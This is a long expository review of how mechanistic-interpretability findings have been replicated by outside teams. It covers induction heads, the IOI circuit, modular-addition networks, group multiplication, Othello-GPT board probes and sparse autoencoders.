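Scherlis also reported how well the simple description of each head accounts for what it does. The Redwood team replaced a head's attention with an idealised pattern and compared the resulting increase in the model's loss with the increase from ablating the head. For the previous-token head, the idealised pattern increased the loss only 1% as much as ablation did, so it recovered 99% of the difference. For the induction head, a simple rule (attend to exact matches and to the first token) recovered about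 65%, and adding matches on the last two tokens raised this to about 75%. The description therefore left out around a quarter of the induction head's contribution, even though the model had only two layers.

The second replicator was Tom Lieberum, a master's student at the University of Amsterdam. He applied the paper's definition to two public models, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, and found likely induction heads in both, mostly from the middle layers onwards. One example is head 20 of layer 21 in GPT-2 XL. Lieberum disagreed with the paper's speculation about how long texts must be for a model to form such heads. He had seen models learn induction easily from texts of four tokens, and thought it depends on the training data.

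Neither replicator started from the paper alone. Both were already investigating induction heads when Anthropic invited them, and Redwood's work was partly inspired by Anthropic's. The acknowledgements also list Lieberum among the people whose detailed correspondence helped clarify the authors' thinking. But Lieberum's test needs only a two-sentence definition and a public model, so a stranger could probably have done the same.

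The comments replicate the finding that induction heads exist, but neither tests the much bolder claim that these heads account for most in-context learning in large models. Invited replications are also a poor guide to how often attempts succeed, because a researcher who had tried and failed to find induction heads would have been less likely to be working on them.

### The IOI circuit in GPT-2 Medium and Pythia

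In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) looked for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 attention heads compared with GPT-2 Small's 144. They had not worked on the original study, but they followed its method of tracing the important heads backwards from the output.

GPT-2 Medium contained every type of component found in GPT-2 Small. The main difference was in the negative heads, which lower the logit of the right name in GPT-2 Small. GPT-2 Medium has one important negative head, which attends to the second mention of the repeated name and lowers that name's logit instead. This helps the model prefer the right name, and the head had the largest effect of any. GPT-2 Medium preferred the right name in all 1,000 test sentences.

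Merullo and colleagues used a larger model because GPT-2 Small is poor at their second task. In this task, the model sees one solved example, then reads that there is a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter on the table, and has to give the color of the pencil. GPT-2 Medium always names one of the three colors, but only 49.6% of its answers are right. Merullo and colleagues took the most important 2% of heads at each stage for both tasks. Of the resulting 32 heads, 25 served both tasks. The color task used three different heads in place of the three inhibition heads, and it used no negative head.

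They then adjusted four heads to make the color circuit behave more like the IOI circuit. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the later heads changed as expected from the IOI account. This is better evidence than the 78% overlap, because a wrong account of what the heads do would be unlikely to lead to a successful repair on another task.

Pythia gives a wider range of models. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, examined IOI in versions with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points in their training on 300 billion tokens. (The 70-million-parameter version never learned the task.) They scored three steps of the algorithm: detecting the repeated name, inhibiting it, and copying the other name. The score for a step is the effect of the heads that pass a test for the expected role, divided by the effect of all heads that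 could contribute. If ablating the heads that pass changes the result by 3 and ablating all heads that could contribute changes it by 4, the score is 75%.

Once the circuit had formed, the scores stayed fairly level, generally above 50%, and were above 70% for the last step. The individual heads were much less stable. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion, while other heads took over. A published list of heads can therefore go out of date within a single training run even though the algorithm stays the same.

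The circuit also varied with model size. The smallest of these models had no duplicate token heads in its circuit, while the others did. The Pythia models' counterparts of the negative heads lowered the score of the wrong name, as in GPT-2 Medium. The negative heads, which worked against the correct answer in the original circuit, are therefore the part of it that has replicated least well. Tigges and colleagues add that all Pythia models share their training data and general design, and that harder tasks might allow a greater variety of algorithms.

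Tigges and colleagues generated their IOI sentences with the original team's program, and one of them, Michael Hanna, had helped to discover the greater-than circuit, which they also studied. For *successor heads*, which raise the logit of "Wednesday" after "Tuesday", they had only a published description. Gould, Ong and colleagues had described these heads in 2023 and explained how to score them, but had not made their code public, so Tigges and colleagues wrote their own version. For each pair of neighbouring days, months or numbers, it checks whether the head favours the right successor over every other item in the set. The description was clearly enough to build a working measure, but without the original code it is hard to know whether the two would give the same scores.

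The timing of induction heads also replicated. In most of the Pythia models, they emerged soon after 2 billion tokens of training, close to the start of the period Olsson and colleagues had reported. In one respect this is stronger support than the two printed comments, because it tests the reported timing in a family of models the original team had not used.

### Why overlap is weak evidence

Studies from 2026 give reasons to doubt that a high overlap, like the 78% between IOI and the color task, shows that two mechanisms are nearly the same, or that a low overlap shows that they differ. These doubts apply even within a single network.

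*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits for six tasks in several models. Circuits made of whole components overlapped substantially in every model. In Google's Gemma-2 models, one search method returned identical circuits for IOI and a Boolean logic task. Once circuits included 5% or more of the components, ablating one task's circuit usually damaged performance on the other tasks about as much as on its own. Circuits made of individual neurons hardly overlapped, except those for two closely related sets of exam questions. So two tasks can share most of their components because the components are large and do many things. Merullo and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection by pointing out that the greater-than circuit looks quite different from IOI's, but their repair of the color task is a better answer to it.

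The opposite mistake is to infer different mechanisms from different lists of connections. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, gave five Pythia models a copying task that induction heads can solve: after A B C D, some other words, and A B C again, the next word should be D. They varied only how common the words were. They searched each model three times for each of five sets of words, which produced 75 circuits. The circuits contained different connections, and the circuits for rare words were larger, so someone comparing the lists would conclude that the models handle rare and common words differently.

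Each circuit nevertheless worked on the words used to find the others. In the four larger models, the connections shared by the circuits for most word sets were enough for at least 99% of a circuit's performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue, and the tests correctly found different mechanisms. The researchers' best explanation of the original result is that the model has several interchangeable routes and that small differences in the input decide which one the search algorithm keeps.

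These findings also weaken a claim in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026). That study found almost no overlap between circuits for differently worded versions of the same task, and concluded that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable. The conclusion could be right, but supporting it requires testing each circuit on the other wordings.

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested whether circuits found on one variant of a task also worked on another, using 136 pairs of variants from four tasks. An IOI variant might have three people instead of two, or a passive sentence instead of an active one. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other variant; in 86, only one did; and in 7, neither did. In GPT-2 Small, none of the seven IOI pairs had circuits that worked in both directions. The original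 IOI circuit may therefore describe the original templates better than it describes the task in general.

This is consistent with the copying experiment, since a rare word requires the same copying as a common one, while a third person or a different sentence structure may require additional work. Rai and colleagues also found that searching on a mixture of two tasks can return one circuit that performs well on both, even when the circuits found separately fail on each other's task. A circuit with high faithfulness may therefore contain two mechanisms.

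Bayat Makou and colleagues intended to use the original ACDC code for their searches, but its measurements broke down on Pythia in preliminary tests. They switched to the reimplementation in AutoCircuit, by Miller and colleagues, who were also doing replication work. Code that works on one model may not be enough to test whether a mechanism transfers to another.

### Modular addition

Researchers replicating results on language models usually have to use whatever networks are available. But small networks that do arithmetic take minutes to train, so anyone can train a new one and examine its internals.

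The standard example is addition modulo a number, which works like hours on a clock, so 7 + 8 is 3 modulo 12. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using about 30% of the possible pairs. The model first memorised those pairs and learned to answer the rest much later, a delayed improvement that researchers call *grokking*.

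Nanda and colleagues found that the network turns numbers into angles. Modulo 12, each step would be 30°, so 7 becomes 210° and 8 becomes 240°. The sum is 450°, the same direction as 90°, and 90° stands for 3. The network doesn't add angles directly. It represents each one by its cosine and sine and combines them according to the school formula

cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

For 210° and 240° this is (−0.87 × −0.5) − (−0.5 × −0.87) = 0, which is the cosine of 90°. The corresponding formula for the sine gives 1. Each possible answer c then gets a logit proportional to

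cos(A + B − C)

where C is the angle for c. The logit is highest when C equals A + B. In the example, the answer 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1.

A lead of 0.13 is small, and modulo 113 it would be almost zero. The network increases the lead by using several step sizes at once. Suppose it also uses steps of 150°. The right answer's neighbours score −0.87 on this second circle, so they total 0 across both circles, while the right answer totals 2. The best wrong answers are now 1 and 5, which total 1, so the lead grows to 1. Nanda and colleagues' main network used five step sizes.

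They published their code, but the text contains nearly everything that a replicator needs. The data are all pairs of numbers below 113, and the architecture fits in a few lines. One setting needs care, a penalty on large weights called weight decay, because without it the network tends to go on memorising. The paper gives its value. (The team was not far removed from the induction-head work. Nanda had co-written the Anthropic paper, and another member was Lieberum, the student who had replicated it.)

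Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), none of whom had been on that team, retrained such networks with small changes and reported a second algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, they call the first algorithm the clock and the second the pizza. The pizza algorithm averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. For 7 and 8, the midpoint lies in the direction of 225°. For 0 and 3, which have the same sum modulo 12, it lies in the opposite direction, at 45°. All pairs with this sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, and each other answer has its own line, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on.

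The clock and pizza algorithms both place the numbers on a circle, so plotting the circle doesn't show which one a network uses. Their logits do. Modulo 12, the pairs 7 + 8, 0 + 3 and 5 + 10 all sum to 3, and the clock algorithm gives the same logits for each. The pizza algorithm's logits are proportional to the distance between the pair's midpoint and the circle's centre, which is 0.97, 0.71 and 0.26 for these pairs. If the two numbers are directly opposite each other, the midpoint is the centre and this circle provides no information about the sum. Circles with other step sizes have to compensate when these logits are small or zero.

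In the main comparison, networks with ordinary attention behaved as if they used the clock algorithm, and networks whose attention always weighted the two numbers equally behaved as if they used the pizza algorithm. Zhong and colleagues also trained networks that seemed to run several algorithms in parallel. On their account, the original finding was correct for the original network, but other networks that learn the task may solve it differently.

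### Two accounts of group multiplication

The next dispute was about the same kind of network. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the approach from modular addition to other groups. A group is a set of operations in which doing any two in succession has the same effect as a single operation in the set, and every operation can be undone. One example, S5, consists of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The network receives two rearrangements and must name the single one that has the same effect as doing both in succession. Two of the three authors had also been on the modular addition team, so the extension was not fully independent of the original work.

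Mathematicians can represent each rearrangement as a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to doing one rearrangement after the other. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the networks learn such matrices, multiply them, and compare the product with every possible answer. The comparison is equivalent to carrying out the two input rearrangements and then undoing the candidate answer. With one standard choice of matrices, the candidate's score is the number of objects that end up where they started, minus 1. Undoing the right answer puts all five objects back in place, so it scores 4. An answer that is wrong by one swap leaves three objects in place and scores 2.

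Networks trained from different random seeds used different matrices. Chughtai and colleagues therefore distinguished strong universality, in which every network learns the same thing, from weak universality, in which every network learns a solution from the same family. Their results supported only the weak form.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes a different algorithm in networks trained on S5 and on the 720 rearrangements of six objects. In this account, the neurons sort rearrangements into *cosets*, which are equal-sized classes such as "all rearrangements that move object 1 to place 4". Suppose the first rearrangement moves object 1 to place 3 and the second moves whatever is in place 3 to place 4. The combined rearrangement must then move object 1 to place 4, which leaves 24 of the 120 candidates in S5. Other cosets narrow the choice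 further.

The two accounts are hard to tell apart from the outputs. If each candidate gets one point for every object it sends to the right place, the right answer gets 5 points and an answer that is wrong by one swap gets 3. For all 120 candidates, this score equals the matrix method's score plus 1, so in this simplified case a network that multiplies matrices and one that checks cosets would produce identical rankings. Evidence that the logits follow the matrix formula therefore can't show that the network multiplies matrices. Settling the question requires examining the neurons.

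In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained their own networks and concluded that the two earlier teams had each correctly described part of the same structure. The weights are built around small sets of vectors, and applying one of the group's matrices, the same ones Chughtai and colleagues had described, to such a set only reorders the vectors in it. The reorderings that leave one particular vector in place form the kind of class that Stander and colleagues had seen.

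A third interpretation could be as mistaken as the first two, so Wu and colleagues tested theirs by turning it into a proof. If an explanation captures how a network works, it should be enough to guarantee a minimum accuracy without trying all 14,400 pairs of inputs. Their proof for S5 took about a third as long as trying every pair, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. For the other 55%, either the explanation fits less well or the proof is too crude. They could not get a meaningful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone, but those explanations may be true and still too incomplete to support a proof.

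The coset paper and the matrix paper have no authors in common. No one on Wu's team worked on either, though one member, Jason Gross, had developed the proof method with Chan in an earlier project. The author lists don't record who consulted whose code, but this probably matters little, because a competent reader could recreate the task and the training from a page of text.

Missing know-how probably does not explain these disagreements, because each team could train a network that solved the task and none disputed that the others had done so. In the clock and pizza case, the networks apparently differed, and retraining under varied conditions was the right way to find out. Retraining could not have settled the disagreement over group multiplication, because the teams were describing much the same weights in different terms. A complete written record lets outsiders rebuild a network, but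 they can still disagree about what it computes until someone finds a test that distinguishes the explanations.

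## Othello-GPT and the board-state probes

Two descriptions of Othello-GPT, a transformer that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, turned out to be compatible. The original team reported that the network represents the board in a complicated way. Someone outside the team downloaded the same network and found that the representation looks simple when the squares are labeled differently.

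Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT to investigate a dispute about language models. Some researchers think these models mostly memorise which words tend to occur together, while others suspect they develop an internal model of whatever the words describe. In a board game, the "world" is the position on the board, so anyone can compute it and compare it with what the network represents internally.

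### Learning Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, which starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so working out who owns a square means following the game from the start.

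Li and colleagues generated 20 million games of random legal moves and trained an eight-layer transformer on them as lists of squares. They did not give it the board, the rules, or the fact that C4 is next to B4. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. They trained another copy on games that never opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time, and none of the test games were in its training data, so memorised games can't explain the result.

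Li and colleagues then trained a probe for each of the 64 squares to classify the square as black, white or empty from the network's activations. They tried linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the activations for each answer, and non-linear probes, which have an extra layer between the activations and the answer. The table shows the range of error rates across the network's eight layers.

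| Probe | Untrained network | Trained on expert games | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7–28.9% | 23.6–24.3% | 20.4–23.1% |
| Non-linear | 25.4–26.4% | 9.4–12.8% | 1.7–11.3% |

A probe that always answers "empty" is wrong about 53% of the time. (A footnote in the paper gives the error as 47%, but that must be the share of right answers, since slightly less than half the squares are empty on average.) Even probes of an untrained network do better, because its activations preserve some information about the moves. The important comparison is therefore between the trained and untrained networks. Training the network greatly improved the accuracy of the non-linear probes but made little difference to the linear ones.

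### Editing the board

To find out whether the network uses the board, Li and colleagues changed the activations and checked whether the predicted moves changed with them.

Suppose E6 holds a white disc, and the goal is to make the network continue as if the disc were black. The probe gives a probability for each colour at E6 based on the network's activations. Li and colleagues used the probe's gradient to adjust the activations in small steps, raising the probability of black. The next layer partly undid the change because it also uses activations from earlier moves, which they had not edited, so they repeated the edit after each later layer.

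The test covered 1,000 positions that can arise in a real game and 1,000 that cannot. It compared the legal moves on the edited board with the same number of the network's top predictions, and counted both the illegal moves the network included and the legal moves it left out. Seven right moves out of eight would therefore count as two errors. The network averaged 0.12 errors for the possible positions and 0.06 for the impossible ones. Without the edit, its predictions averaged 2.68 and 2.59 errors when scored against the same altered boards.

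Since each wrong move counts twice, an error of 0.12 means about one wrong move per 17 positions. The impossible positions are especially good evidence because the network can't have memorized moves for positions that never occur. Li and colleagues concluded that the network computes the board state and uses it, and that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

### Mine and yours

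If that were right, it would be a problem for much of interpretability. Sparse autoencoders, for example, assume that networks represent concepts as directions, which a linear probe should be able to find. Neel Nanda, who had also worked on modular addition, doubted the result and examined the released network himself. He writes in the blog post *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that the core results took him about 20 hours.

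He noticed a neuron that responded to a white disc on D1 together with a black one on E2 on odd-numbered moves, and to the same squares with the colours swapped on even-numbered moves. This suggested that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than whether it is black or white. That makes sense for a network that plays both sides, since the rules are the same for both players.

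A small calculation shows why the original linear probes failed. Let m be +1 if a disc is "mine" (it belongs to the player about to move) and −1 if it is "yours". Let t be +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. If black counts as +1 and white as −1, the disc's colour is m × t:

| Disc | m | Turn | t | Colour | m × t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine | +1 | Black | +1 | Black | +1 |
| Yours | −1 | Black | +1 | White | −1 |
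| Mine | +1 | White | −1 | White | −1 |
| Yours | −1 | White | −1 | Black | +1 |

A linear probe can only compute something of the form

a × m + b × t + k

and answer "black" when the result is positive. To get both black cases right, it needs a + b + k and −a − b + k to be positive. Their sum is 2k, so k must be positive. To get both white cases right, it needs −a + b + k and a − b + k to be negative. Their sum is also 2k, so k must be negative. No choice of a, b and k satisfies both conditions.

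A non-linear probe has no such difficulty. For example, it can compute

|m + t| − 1

which is 1 when m and t are equal and −1 when they differ. Nanda suspected that the original probes had done something like this. They would then have worked out the colour themselves from two simpler facts, each of which the network represents linearly.

He checked the idea by training a linear probe only on positions with Black to move. In those positions t is always +1, so the colour equals m, and the probe's accuracy was almost perfect. The probe also worked fairly well on White's turns once he swapped "black" and "white" in its answers.

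Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg published the full study as *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). Linear probes for mine, yours and empty reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for linear probes for black, white and empty. They also used a simpler edit to change a disc from "yours" to "mine", adding the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the activations at each layer. This gave an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the original method. They also erased discs by adding the "empty" direction, with 0.02 errors.

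### What the outsider had

Nanda thanks Kenneth Li for releasing the weights, dataset and code, and writes that the project would not have been possible without them. He also thanks Li and two of Li's co-authors on the original paper, David Bau and Martin Wattenberg, for comments and advice. Wattenberg then co-wrote the second paper, so it is not an independent replication. It is still credible in an unusual way, because Nanda gathered that Wattenberg had expected the representation to be truly non-linear. Chris Olah, a well-known interpretability researcher, had predicted that it would be linear.

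The code contained at least one detail missing from the paper. Li and colleagues had built on an existing codebase that uses *dropout*, which switches off random activations during training. Someone who had only the paper might have left dropout out by accident and got a somewhat different network. A network trained with dropout tends to develop backups for its components, which makes ablations and edits harder to interpret, so Nanda recommends training a new network without it.

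Still, "would not have been possible" is probably too strong, because the paper describes the architecture, the vocabulary and how to generate the games, and other teams have since trained such networks. The released files reduced what might have been weeks of work to a weekend. The original team had every file that Nanda had, but lacked the idea of relabelling the squares. They were also right that linear probes for black and white perform badly, so an exact replication would have confirmed their numbers without correcting their interpretation.

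### A board on which no disc changes colour

An accuracy of 75% is less impressive than it may sound, because a probe can get many squares right without any information about captures. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes judging such scores against a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the accuracy a classifier can achieve from simple facts about the input, without using the network. The ceiling is the accuracy it could achieve from the whole input, which is 100% in Othello because the moves determine the board.

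Garg computed three baselines for labelling squares black, white or empty. A classifier given only the move number and the square's position was right 62% of the time. Adding information about the latest moves raised this to 66%. The third version also received the information on a board where discs never change colour, namely whether anyone had played on the square, which player did and how long ago, and it reached 80%.

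Garg then downloaded the original network and trained new probes on 1,000 fresh games. The score of a probe is the share of the gap between floor and ceiling that it closes:

(accuracy − floor) / (1 − floor)

The linear probe for black and white was right 74.5% of the time, which is below the floor of 80%, so its score is negative (−0.30). The linear probe for mine and yours was right 98.6% of the time, and its floor was 81%, so it closed about 92% of the gap between the floor and perfect accuracy. The network must therefore contain information about captures.

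The 74.5% is even less impressive than it looks, because about 46% of the squares in Garg's sample were empty. These are easy to classify, since a square is empty until someone plays there. If the probe got all of them right, it was right about only 53% of the discs, barely better than chance. This is roughly what the calculation with m and t predicts.

In Garg's study, the non-linear probe for black and white closed only 45% of the gap, but this probably understates what the network contains. Garg used about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than the original team, and got an accuracy of 89%. The original probe's accuracy of 98.3% would close more than 90% of the same gap, though this comparison is rough because the test positions were different. Garg acknowledges that the floor could also be higher if the classifier received a crude estimate of which discs had changed colour.

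### Rules for particular squares

Probes can show that the network has computed the board state, but not how. A person would update the board after each move, but an eight-layer transformer can't make 60 updates in a row, so it has to work out the position more directly.

In 2024, Lin and colleagues proposed that the network relies on a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of narrow rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) extends that analysis and describes a neuron that responds when a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. The neuron then marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the opponent. Other neurons, in later layers, respond to patterns that make a particular move legal.

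Singh and colleagues automated the search for such rules. For each neuron, they trained a *decision tree*, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict how strongly the neuron responds. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, the tree explained more than 70% of the variation in the neuron's response. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when they replaced the outputs of the well-predicted neurons with those of the trees, but its performance fell sharply when they removed these neurons instead.

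They also tested individual rules. If some neurons recognise that a move is legal along a certain diagonal, ablating them should reduce the move's predicted probability more when that diagonal makes it legal than when a row does. On average, the probability fell by 0.057 in the first case (the test) and 0.031 in the second (the control). The difference was clearer for severe failures. Outside the middle of the board, the probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the test cases and 0.76% of the controls.

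Even so, the network usually still predicted the move after the ablation. More than half the neurons in layer 5 fell below the 70% threshold, and trees limited to four questions in a row can't express longer rules. Singh and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Maar that found a more general mechanism for carrying changes of ownership from one move to the next, so the network seems to combine narrow rules with a broader mechanism.

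### Networks trained afresh

Nanda and Garg both used the released weights, so their work could expose a bad analysis but not show whether another training run would produce the same representation.

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained new networks for *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*. They worked at Harvard, like several of the original authors, but none of them had been on either earlier team. In their eight-layer network, the accuracy of linear probes for "mine" and "yours" rose from 90.8% in the first layer to 99.5% in the last, and was within 0.1 percentage points of Nanda and colleagues' figure in every layer. This is unusually close for a separate training run. In their acknowledgements, Hazineh and colleagues thank Nanda and Li for releasing their Othello-GPT models, but do not explain how they used them.

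They also trained smaller networks themselves, so these did not come from anyone else's files. One with a single layer and a single attention head predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. Linear probes also worked on the small networks, and their accuracy after the first layer was similar whether a network had one, four or eight layers.

Hazineh and colleagues took two possible moves from the same position, edited the activations at a single layer after one move to represent the board after the other, and compared the resulting logits. In the eight-layer network, the edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. They had no effect in the last two layers, although the probes were still almost perfect there. The edits failed altogether in single-layer networks, and the researchers concluded that shallow networks do not use the board representation to choose moves.

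That conclusion goes too far. After the last layer, the network only converts the activations into scores for the moves, which is too simple a step to apply the rules of Othello to a new board. Li and colleagues had already pointed out that an edit made too late leaves the network without enough computation to respond to it. A one-layer network could compute part of the board state with its attention head and use it in the MLP layer that follows, and an edit made after both would not reveal this.

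In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard of the University of Copenhagen retrained seven kinds of language model on the original team's data: GPT-2, Bart, T5, Flan-T5, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on all the random games, all seven made illegal predictions less than 0.1% of the time, so more than one architecture can learn the rules from lists of moves. Predicting two moves in a row was harder, with error rates between 2.8% and 6.2%.

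They did not use board probes. Their objections are that probes can pick up accidental correlations, that they say nothing about how the network arranges its information as a whole, and that they therefore miss properties such as which squares are neighbours. Instead, Yuan and Søgaard compared the networks with each other. They gave two networks the same games, looked for a linear transformation that would turn one network's activations into the other's, and measured how well the results lined up. The similarity ranged from 69.2% to 97.2%. (Their abstract speaks of "up to 99% accuracy".)

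This similarity seems to be weaker evidence for an internal board than the probes, though Yuan and Søgaard consider it stronger. Two networks can be similar because both represent the latest move and how far the game has gone, even if neither represents the board. The networks had also trained on only 20,000 games each. The most similar pair, Bart and Mistral, reached 97.2% on random games when each still predicted illegal moves about a third of the time. The comparison includes no untrained networks, so we can't tell how similar two networks would look if they had learned nothing.

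A probe could be picking up an accidental correlation, and editing the model's internal board state is a stronger test of this. If changing the activations the probe reads also changes the model's predicted moves as the rules of Othello require, the correlation is not just a coincidence.

### Decoded, used and coherent

"Othello-GPT has a world model" can mean that a probe can decode the board from the activations, that the network uses this information to choose moves, or that it has one coherent model of the game. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

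Researchers outside the original team have repeated the decoding several times, in the released network and in new ones. These are the best accuracies that each study found in any layer:

| Study | Network | Linear, black/white | Non-linear, black/white | Linear, mine/yours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Original | 79.6% | 98.3% | – |
| Nanda and colleagues | Original | 75.0% | 98.7% | 99.6% |
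| Hazineh and colleagues | Retrained | 75.8% | – | 99.5% |
| Garg | Original | 74.5% | 89.2% | 98.6% |

The linear black/white probe scores four or five points lower in all the later studies than in the original, but this difference doesn't change the conclusion. None of the studies explains it, though the choice of test positions may be responsible.

The evidence that the network uses the board is good but less independent. The most convincing test is still the one with 1,000 edited positions, and the only team to repeat it included Wattenberg. Nanda had earlier edited only a handful of examples, and some of those edits worked only after he adjusted their strength. Hazineh and colleagues repeated the general finding in a network they describe as their own, using a different kind of edit and averaging over 50 games. Singh and colleagues also report that ablating neurons with known rules makes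 the network worse at predicting the corresponding moves. Garg's method doesn't test whether the network uses the board.

None of these studies directly tests whether the model is coherent, meaning that it gives the same board and the same legal moves for any two sequences of moves that lead to the same position. High accuracy on single squares does not establish this, because even 99.6% accuracy leaves on average one wrong square in every four boards.

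Other findings suggest that the network also uses shortcuts. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the legal moves sometimes became readable at an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in a game, most of the remaining squares may be legal, so a rough rule can replace the full calculation. Yet editing the network's board representation changed the moves as expected across 1,000 late positions, with an average of 0.112 errors. The network apparently uses both the board and the shortcuts.

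The results also depend on the training data. The network that Li and colleagues trained on expert games made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time, and even their best non-linear probes misclassified 9.4% of its board squares. It had far fewer games to learn from, and expert players avoid most of the strange positions that random play produces. Later teams found near-perfect board representations in networks trained on millions of random games.

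## Training sparse autoencoders outside the original lab

Several teams retrained Othello-GPT without reporting much trouble. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are harder to train, because a run can finish without an error message and still leave most of the dictionary useless. Some researchers outside Anthropic who trained SAEs on language models have described in detail what went wrong and who helped them.

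### What Anthropic published

In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues reported using a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to break down the activations of a one-layer transformer's 512-neuron MLP layer into mostly interpretable features. The dictionary they examined most closely had 4,096 features. One feature responds to Arabic script and another to DNA sequences. When they held a feature at a high value, the model wrote the matching kind of text. They also trained an SAE on a copy of the transformer with shuffled weights. The only features they could interpret there each responded to a single token, so the richer features must reflect something the original transformer had learned.

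Anthropic let readers browse the features of 90 dictionaries online. It also trained the transformer on the Pile, a public collection of texts, to make the experiments easier to reproduce. But it apparently did not release its code or any weights, so outsiders could not rerun the experiments and had to train their SAEs on a different transformer.

Researchers outside the original lab had the appendix of training advice from Bricken and colleagues, who concede that they had not rigorously tested each recommendation and relied on intuition and anecdotes. In their list of contributions, they add that it is "hard for the other authors to communicate just how much work" two team members had put into trying out algorithms and settings.

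The appendix is also unclear about λ, the weight of the sparsity penalty. The printed formula adds up the squared errors across the 512 neurons, but the explanation beneath it describes an average. One of Anthropic's SAEs used λ = 0.004. With that value, if the feature strengths add up to 10, the penalty is 0.04. If the squared errors add up to 5.12, their average is 0.01, so the penalty is four times the averaged error but less than 1% of the summed error. A replicator who copied 0.004 and programmed the formula as printed would get a penalty 512 times too weak.

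### How features die

An SAE computes the strength of each feature as

f = max(0, z), where z = w · (x − b) + c

Here x is the activation, b is the constant that the SAE adds back when it rebuilds x, w is the feature's weights, and c is another constant. The SAE's *encoder* does this calculation, and its *decoder* holds the directions and adds them up.

During training, a program repeatedly calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. If a feature's z is −3 on some input, a small change might make it −2.99, but the feature's strength is 0 either way, so this input gives no reason to change the feature's weights. A feature whose z is negative on every input therefore stays inactive, and researchers call it *dead*.

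The sparsity penalty pushes all feature activations down, so a large penalty coefficient λ makes some features stop activating entirely. With a small λ, many features activate on a large share of tokens and have no clear meaning.

### Nanda's replication

Neel Nanda was one of the outside researchers Anthropic invited to comment on its paper. In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023), he describes training SAEs on a public one-layer transformer with 2,048 neurons. Each SAE had 16,384 features, or eight per neuron, as in Anthropic's main dictionary. Training used 2 billion tokens, compared with Anthropic's 8 billion, and took about 12 hours on a single graphics card. He concluded that the core results seem to replicate.

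His main numerical result is that the SAE recovered 92% of the loss. The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, and the score comes from comparing three values of it:

loss recovered = (Z − S) / (Z − M)

Google DeepMind trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2 XL. The model's normal loss was 2.88. It rose to 3.06 when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaced the real activations, and to somewhere above 10 when zeros replaced them. Taking the loss with zeros as 10 means the reconstruction avoids 6.94 of the 7.12 increase that zeros cause, or about 97.5%.

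Replacing a layer's activations with zeros is a weak baseline. In Nanda's transformer, replacing them with their averages, which contain no information about the text, already recovered 25% of the gap. Measured from that baseline, his SAE's score drops from 92% to (92 − 25) / (100 − 25), or 89%.

The comparison with zeroed activations is even less demanding in the residual stream, where zeros delete everything the model has computed so far. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI report an SAE for GPT-4 that recovers 98.2% of the loss. But with this SAE in place, GPT-4 predicts text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

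Nanda's SAE recovered 92% of the loss, compared with 79% for Anthropic's main dictionary. These scores don't show which SAE is better, because the two transformers differ and using more features at once can raise an SAE's score. The April 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a series of informal research notes, compares three SAEs of equal size on a one-layer model. They recovered 98.3%, 96.4% and 91.4% of the loss, with about 100, 39 and 20 features active per token, respectively.

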